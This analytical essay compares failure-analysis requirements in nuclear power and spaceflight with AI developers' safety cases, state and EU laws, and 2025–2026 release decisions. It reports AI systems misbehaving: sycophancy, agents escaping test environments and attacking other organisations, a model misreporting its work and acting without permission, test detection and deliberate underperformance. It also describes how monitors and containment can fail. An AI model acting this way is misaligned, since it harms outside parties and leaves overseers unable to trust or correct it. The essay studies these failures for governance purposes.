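The best evidence that compulsory failure analysis can work comes from nuclear power. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessments to estimate how often different sequences of failures would damage a reactor core. These assessments combine fault trees with event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial problem such as a leaking pipe.

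The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen directed for the US government, applied this method to two American plants. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that smaller leaks, equipment problems and human error contributed more to the risk.

At first the finding had little effect. Reviewers criticised the study for understating its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, in which human error makes a small leak worse.

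In 1988 the commission told every US plant operator to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all used a probabilistic risk assessment. It also adopted a rule that year requiring plants to be able to cope for a set time with a complete loss of alternating-current power, a danger highlighted in risk assessments done before then. By the commission's 1997 summary of the operators' results, few had reported a "vulnerability", a word they could largely define for themselves. But nearly all had identified improvements, hundreds in total, including better emergency procedures and changes to backup power and cooling.

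These repairs are better evidence that failure analysis helped than the accident record is. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but operators also improved their training and shared more information after Three Mile Island. A repair is easier to trace to a weakness that an analyst found at a particular plant. Some operators may have planned their repairs anyway, but probably not all of them.

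Probabilistic risk assessment still depends on which hazards people include. Japanese regulators had not required plant operators to include tsunamis in these assessments before one knocked out most of the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. After the Challenger accident, the National Research Council urged NASA to adopt probabilistic methods but warned that they should not replace good engineering.

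### What made the difference

These cases are a biased sample, because disasters lead to inquiries while a part that engineers redesign after an analysis attracts little attention. NASA's analyses probably led to many changes that nobody remembers. The cases are therefore better evidence of how compulsory analysis fails than of how often it fails.

A pre-mortem that only identified more hazards would probably not have saved the Challenger or Nimrod crews, because the joint was already on NASA's critical items list and the fire hazard was already in the Nimrod safety case. Managers needed to act on the hazards already recorded.

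Whether people acted on a failure analysis depended heavily on how disruptive the fix was. A surgical team that has forgotten the antibiotics can give them before the first cut, and a nuclear operator can rewrite an emergency procedure without closing the plant. But redesigning the booster joint could have grounded the shuttle for a long time. This fits decision theory's prediction that requiring failure analysis may lead to many small repairs and few cancellations.

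The rule for items that nobody could agree were safe also mattered. Before the Challenger accident, managers could keep flying with a critical item if they accepted a written justification for it. Afterwards, NASA reviewed every critical item again and engineers had to redesign any that did not pass, so a weak argument now led to a redesign. They found failure modes that earlier analyses had missed and more problems to fix before the next flight. The shock of seven deaths must explain some of this extra care.

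Organizations also tended to produce whatever the rules measured. Ontario measured whether teams completed a checklist, and hospitals reported almost perfect completion. US courts examined whether agencies had followed the procedure, and some agencies wrote documents mainly to withstand lawsuits. The experiments on accountability suggest a similar danger when people can satisfy a reviewer by following a template. For the coding agent, a regulator could ask not only whether the team had finished its fault tree, but also which server labels it had checked and what it had corrected.

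The person who grants exceptions needs some independence from the schedule. Mulloy was responsible for the boosters' readiness and could waive his own constraint. QinetiQ was formally independent but approved work it had not read. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't profit from a plant's electricity, employs engineers who can question an analysis, and can order a reactor to shut down. An AI developer could approximate this by holding the coding agent's launch until someone outside the launch team had read the analysis and confirmed the repairs. If that person needed the chief executive's permission to refuse, the decision would again rest with someone responsible for the launch, much as it did with NASA's waiver.

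## What AI developers write before a release

In the United States, an AI developer can release a model without the kind of government licence that a company needs to run a nuclear reactor. However, three US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring large developers to write down how they handle severe risks. The developers also have their own procedures, some of which require more than the laws do.

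### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

Such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. By the day of the release, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of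 the risks from using its models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose their reasoning about failure, but it sets no standard for that reasoning. A developer could satisfy the law by drawing fault trees for a dozen disasters or by running a few capability tests, as long as it described its approach truthfully and followed it. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of its own and found that the law agreed with them only partially or vaguely.

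The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If the coding agent ran on a large enough model, its developer would have to publish a transparency report, but the report could probably omit the incorrect server labels.

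The strongest part of SB 53 may be its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises that an independent team will review every safeguard before launch and then skips the review, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days afterwards to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so it could drop an inconvenient promise, launch the model, and explain the change later. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to make fewer promises.

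Supporters see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. This makes sense when officials know less about the technology than the companies do. But the benefits come mostly through later laws, and the state gains little influence over the next release.

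New York's legislature originally went further, passing a RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the final version replaced the ban with duties close to California's. From January 2027, developers must file disclosures, publish and follow a risk framework, and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the final version also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York's requirements could still become stricter,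 because *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules.

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe its methods and the lead auditor must sign the report, which makes this stricter than the arrangement for the Nimrod, where QinetiQ approved work it had not read. But the auditor examines whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

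From January 2027, Illinois can also bar a large developer from releasing a model in the state if the developer does not have a current disclosure statement on file, listing its business names, Illinois addresses, owners and contacts. This requirement does not depend on how dangerous the model is, so a developer would not break the law by filing a risk assessment that predicts a disaster.

### The European Union

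The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Providers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply.

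The code comes closest to requiring a failure analysis. A provider that signs it agrees to identify severe risks, work out scenarios in which they could happen, estimate how likely and harmful they are, and decide whether the risks are acceptable with a margin for error. The provider sends the results to the EU's AI Office in a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify accepting the remaining risk and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, so a list of test scores is not enough.

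Providers that sign also agree not to go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves. The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the provider.

| Law | Main documents | Largest penalty | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
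| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report by launch; summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Framework; disclosures; incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | No approval needed |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Much the same as California, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if the developer has no current disclosure statement |
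| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework; model report with a justification for accepting the risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it beforehand |

For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be €600 million, which is enough to affect a release decision. A $1 million penalty would be 0.005% of that turnover if a dollar equalled a euro. The American penalties also apply to missing documents, false statements and broken promises rather than to the harm a model does. In the earlier decision-theory example, they make skipping the analysis more expensive but barely change what a developer gains by releasing despite an alarm.

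### Procedures inside the companies

OpenAI's capability and safeguards reports go to its Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend against a release but can't block it. Under its governance framework, OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers and decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless added safeguards reduce that risk enough.

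Setting the scores beforehand is good practice, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which makes it easy to explain away a bad result. The tiers also vary in quality. OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It relies largely on monitoring after release to deal with harmful manipulation, such as election interference, so much of the analysis of that risk would come after the harm had started.

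In August, OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic writes risk reports every three to six months under the policy it revised in February 2026. A report can cover several models and the company's safeguards as a whole, which suits dangers that build up inside the company over time. But the reports follow a calendar rather than launches, so the company may decide to release a model between two reports. The policy also requires an outside review in some circumstances.

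Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company tests models at intervals to detect when one is approaching a level. Once a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, and the model can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. Google chooses the levels, the governance body and the standard of adequacy. The 2025 version also extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

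### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI published its most demanding procedure on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It applies to training runs, not public releases, and covers runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run at the frontier. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

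Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. The safety case has to cover three kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment training:** Staff and automated systems check the training data and the graders that score the model. AI agents look for faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and repair them. The team also tracks whether the model notices that it is in a test and changes its behaviour.
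- **Containment:** The team secures the closed environment in which the model works and the computers underneath it, and testers keep trying to break out. The company stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** Monitors should catch nearly all known types of misbehaviour. Each high-priority alert has a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges it in time, the training run pauses automatically.

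Someone else then looks for flaws in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team must reply before the safety case goes to several senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

If someone finds a problem after training starts that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. After a serious incident, OpenAI should investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace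 every later use of a misaligned model's output. This matters because one model may write training data for another or grade its answers.

Several of these features match the evidence from experiments and other fields. The automatic pause doesn't depend on anyone's courage or mood, and it would have dealt with the coding agent's unanswered night alerts. The dissent report gives a colleague permission to criticise, and the separate risk estimate makes the team less likely to believe its own most hopeful figure. But the dissenter may be an assigned critic with no real objection, and experiments suggest that assigned critics change minds less than sincere ones. The team also only has to answer the criticism, not fix the problem.

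The vetoes are a bigger change. Suppose each of three reviewers would stop a dangerous run half the time. If they judged independently, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But if each also objected to 10% of safe runs, together they would block about 27% of safe runs. Both figures are probably too high, because the reviewers read the same safety case, work for the same chief executive and may share the same blind spots. The research leader may also be judging a run that he or she is responsible for, much as Mulloy judged his own boosters.

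OpenAI wants performance reviews to hold the leaders in charge of training accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident. That gives them a reason to take the work seriously. It might also tempt them to classify an incident as minor, so it's important that the records can't be altered.

Starting with training partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers write safety cases too late. It also covers a period when models have already caused harm, as in the Hugging Face breach. In August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards. OpenAI was already stopping runs, so it needed rules for when to restart them.

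But a model that was safe to train may still be unsafe to sell. The training case for the coding agent might show that it can't escape its test servers but not cover customers who mislabel their own servers. The guidelines also don't give anyone a matching veto over a public launch.

Bu reports that OpenAI is putting the guidelines into practice and expects to keep changing them. They are still only promises, but California could penalise OpenAI for ignoring them if the company wrote them into its legally required framework, or perhaps if it falsely claimed to follow them. Their effect also depends heavily on whether employees feel safe writing an honest dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the company's oversight bodies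 that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, the next employee asked to write a dissent report will probably think of the dismissals.

### Anthropic's nine pathways

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's 60-page report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 could cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic spent about six months on the report and concluded that the risk was very low. Bowman, a researcher at the company, considers the report the first safety case from a frontier developer about a misaligned model causing a catastrophe. Anthropic called it a risk report because "safety case" implies a rigour that the field doesn't yet have.

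The team had first planned to argue that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no tendency to attempt it, and that people would notice and stop any attempt. Each argument was meant to be strong enough on its own that if one was mistaken, the team could still rely on the other two.

None of the three arguments was strong enough. The argument from capability was weak because current models, if unmonitored, can already "do a lot of quite scary things". Bowman is fairly convinced that the models have no hidden malicious aims, but the team couldn't rule out that something unusual in a conversation would occasionally make a model act out of character. No frontier developer, including Anthropic, had all the monitoring it would need to make the third argument compelling, because of obstacles with privacy, infrastructure and response times.

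The team switched to something closer to a fault tree. It listed nine pathways to catastrophe, each defined by the key harmful action the model would have to take. For example, the model might tamper with safety research results, steal its own weights, or sabotage government decisions. Each action could lead to a disaster, though it usually wouldn't be one in itself.

Next, the team collected a few dozen smaller claims about the model and its surroundings, such as what the alignment tests had found and which monitor would react to which behaviour. For each pathway, it then wrote a couple of pages on why the relevant claims, taken together, meant the risk was low. For stolen weights, the argument might be that the model rarely tries such things, lacks the permissions it would need, and would set off an alarm by moving so large a file. Several arguments can rely on the same claim, so one false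 claim can weaken several at once.

The conclusion about sabotage in general depends on the list of pathways being representative. Bowman says the team kept refining the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out the nine pathways would rule out the wider risk. That is sensible, but a missing pathway could be as easy to overlook as the missing branches in Fischhoff and colleagues' fault trees.

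Anthropic had two groups review the report. An internal team that tests the company's alignment work had access to the same information, checked the facts and wrote a critique. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had no financial relationship with Anthropic, read a less redacted version and could question many parts of the company. Both groups disagreed with some details or framing but accepted the conclusion. It took several attempts to work out what METR should see and how.

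According to Bowman, the team spent most of its time asking what would happen if the model did something strange: who would see it, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. The team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the pathways depended on it. It also found that a neglected method for studying a model's internal workings could make part of the argument much stronger. The team had not discovered these practical limits in earlier exercises on hypothetical future models.

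This is good evidence that writing a safety case can change what a company knows and what it decides to fix. It doesn't show whether a safety case can change a release decision, because Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and didn't finish the report until that autumn. If the report had found that the risk was high, Anthropic would have had to restrict or withdraw a product that customers were already using. Bowman expects later reports to be faster and advises other developers to start very early.

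### How well the documents predict

Risk reports are partly forecasts, and outsiders have begun to check some of their claims. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In a separate assessment on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

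According to METR, the August report was wrong about something happening inside the company that wrote it. This is more worrying than a wrong prediction about the distant future, and it affects the rest of the analysis. If models improve twice as fast, the newest model at the end of a six-month study will be as far ahead of the studied model as it would previously have been after a year. Safeguards that the company judged adequate would also become outdated sooner.

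METR's estimate has limits too. Readers can't fully check who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help others speed up. But the disagreement suggests that outside review is useful, because it shows that METR, which had accepted the first report's conclusion, doesn't always agree.

For common failures, developers can estimate a rate instead of only judging that the risk is low. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to forecast, before launch, how often a new model will misbehave. They take past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. The method revealed a behaviour that developers would have been unlikely to list in a table of failure modes. GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator while giving the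 impression that it had searched for something.

The company can compare such a forecast with what happens after launch. If a team predicts one bad reply in 10,000 and finds one in 1,000, it learns that its method is unreliable and can correct the next forecast. Safety cases about catastrophes almost never get this kind of feedback.

Replaying old conversations works much less well for rare failures. If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 100,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that handles 10 million conversations a day could produce about 300 such replies daily. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a new ability. Customers of an earlier chatbot never gave it an administrator login, so their conversations would be a poor guide to the coding agent.

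All of these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but some models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%, and running more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong number. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Replaying real conversations helps because they look like ordinary use, but a model that acts through tools may still detect that the server it is using is fake.

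Models that deliberately underperform are a particular problem for a process that relies on tests to rule out dangers. In OpenAI's framework, a low score can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, while a high score leads to further investigation. A model that underperforms on purpose would therefore receive less scrutiny. Developers need evidence that a low score reflects what the model can do. For example, they can train it further on the task and see whether its performance suddenly jumps.

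## Release decisions in which a warning was on record

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT that some of its testers thought behaved oddly. In 2026 it continued tests after two employees warned that the monitoring was inadequate, and later that year it cancelled a release because of what its researchers had found. These cases resemble the decisions that failure analysis is meant to improve more closely than any experiment does, because people inside the company had real doubts while facing a launch date.

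### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a version that was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later acknowledged that this behaviour could be a risk to mental health.

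OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

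OpenAI saw its choice as whether to hold back an update that had measured well because of a few testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because users had reacted well to it. In its account, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the person who decided. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

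The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which OpenAI had also started using as one of the rewards in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy under control. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so the test could hide the sycophancy that the new reward may have helped cause. The changes had also looked beneficial when OpenAI examined them one at a time, so a table with a row for each change might have missed the problem too.

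The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers, though this is easier to say now that the testers have turned out to be right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 23% chance of a serious problem. That might not be enough to justify cancelling it, but it would justify waiting a few days while somebody asked the testers what was bothering them. A pre-mortem might have been useful here, because some people in the company had been discussing sycophancy and others had noticed something wrong with the model, but nobody seems to have connected the two.

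OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even small updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

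### Two emails about monitoring

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by Business Standard, says that two employees emailed top executives because they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

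Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI did not notice in time to stop them.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, includes OpenAI's reply. Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously, has dedicated channels for reporting them, and acts immediately when outside researchers report flaws. Some outside researchers had told the Times that OpenAI dismissed them at first. Pusateri also said that the company had slowed some of its development and recognised that it needed to improve faster.

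The company's statement in August partly supports the two employees. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models, which it considered the most dangerous activities. It did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for any model above a certain capability level. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

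A pre-mortem would probably have added little to the emails. The employees had identified a specific weakness months in advance and had told people with the power to fix it. A rule that someone must answer each criticism, like the one in OpenAI's September guidelines for training, might not have helped either, since the executives did answer, and their answer was about the schedule. The employees needed someone who was not responsible for the schedule and could stop the tests until the monitoring was in place. Staff told the Times that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved.

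The journalists saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously and have an interest in being seen as right. The emails were about a gap in monitoring, and an executive could have accepted that the gap existed without expecting an attack on another company. Still, the executives did not need to predict this failure to justify better monitoring, because it would have been worthwhile against many others.

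### Findings that did stop a plan

From July 2026 onwards, OpenAI repeatedly stopped work that it had planned to continue.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run, with no end date | The attack, and early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity |
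| 25 September | Training of its latest models | Agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests of the model's behaviour |

In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, Axios reported. He also told a journalist quoted by thezvi that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI did pause training, but other research and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told the magazine that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not including the cost of the delays.

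The September pause also came after incidents had occurred. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of incidents from the summer. In one, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

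The cancelled release is more relevant to failure analysis, because OpenAI acted before the model reached the public. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised concerns during testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The coding agent's developer would have good reason to worry about such a model, since it might delete a database without permission and not report it.

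News reports differ on what OpenAI decided. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model. Zeff's account fits Ray's, because it says OpenAI planned to work on the safety of later models instead.

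It is less clear who made the decision, since Jain explained it publicly but may not have made it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls it "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not make such a choice. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said that people need a way to determine how the company reached it. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, or an executive just became nervous. Each explanation would suggest a different lesson for anyone designing a requirement.

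The same company launched a model with a behavioural problem in 2025 and cancelled one in 2026. The change it promised after GPT-4o may be part of the reason, since its new list of grounds for blocking a launch included deception. The evidence was also stronger in 2026 because test results supported the researchers' concerns, while in 2025 the measurements had conflicted with a few testers' impressions.

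OpenAI also had more to lose by releasing a bad model in September 2026, and less to lose by waiting. Its agents had attacked other organisations, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Customers already had a strong alternative, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Astra was an upgrade to a product only a few weeks old, so cancelling it was much easier than cancelling the product itself would have been.

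The security specialist Joshua Saxe made a similar point about the August pause in a comment that thezvi quotes. He argues that OpenAI was simply pursuing its own interests, because models that break out of their containers cause security problems and legal risk for the company that trains them. Saxe finds this reassuring, since the public then doesn't have to depend on enlightened executives. thezvi replies that OpenAI had long taken less care than even its own interests required. They can both be right, but if Saxe is right, developers will be much slower to stop for dangers that fall mainly on other people, as in the decision-theory example with partial harm.

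Tests and researchers willing to raise concerns about the model stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a pre-mortem or a safety case did so. This is good evidence that warnings can change a release decision, but weaker evidence that developers need a new kind of document.

### Time to be careful, and freedom to object

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wants frontier developers to operate more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that keep a human mistake from becoming a disaster. He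 doesn't think new rules alone would be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's testimony about whether written analysis is enough deserves a lot of weight because he was in charge of producing that analysis. He complained that people had too little time, and requiring another document would make that worse unless the launch date could move. The pace in September 2026 makes his complaint believable, since OpenAI launched three models that month and was preparing a fourth for October. But his view of the company's culture doesn't show which of the 12 launches would have gone differently with another month of work. He also published the essay five days after OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled a launch, which shows that a company can sometimes stop a launch even when it is in a hurry.

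Careful staff also have to feel safe objecting, so OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang is relevant. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of two outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each employee's account. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. Korbak reports hearing that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, but getting no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that she had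 been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke its information policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

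Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the relevant messages and policies are private. The two accounts are also partly compatible. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it, so they could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule as OpenAI now interprets it. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

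None of the reasons the researchers say they were given involved criticising a launch. The case is therefore better evidence of the risks of working with outside reviewers than of the risks of objecting internally. Those risks are still a serious problem for failure analysis, because an outside reviewer who knows little about a system depends on employees to explain what the documents leave out. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is right.

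There is also some evidence that OpenAI's staff felt fairly free to speak before the dismissals. In July, 394 of them signed a public letter calling for slower development, and in September researchers' concerns helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. It is hard to know whether that has changed, because the warning about a chilling effect comes from former employees, and current employees who are afraid to speak are the least likely to confirm it in public. If an outside body surveyed staff anonymously every few months, the results would be better evidence than either side's statements.

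### Warnings that never became news

Like the disasters in other fields, these cases are a skewed sample, and they probably make companies seem less responsive to warnings than they are, because a warning that leads to a quiet fix rarely becomes news. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra might have stayed private, since OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. thezvi suspects that every developer has had training runs fail, and notes that Anthropic described in a risk report how it had to rewind the training of its Mythos model because of an alignment mistake.

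These cases also all come from OpenAI. 杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar attacks by their own models, but nobody outside those companies knows whether employees had warned them too. OpenAI may stand out because it ignores more warnings, or because more of its staff talk to journalists.

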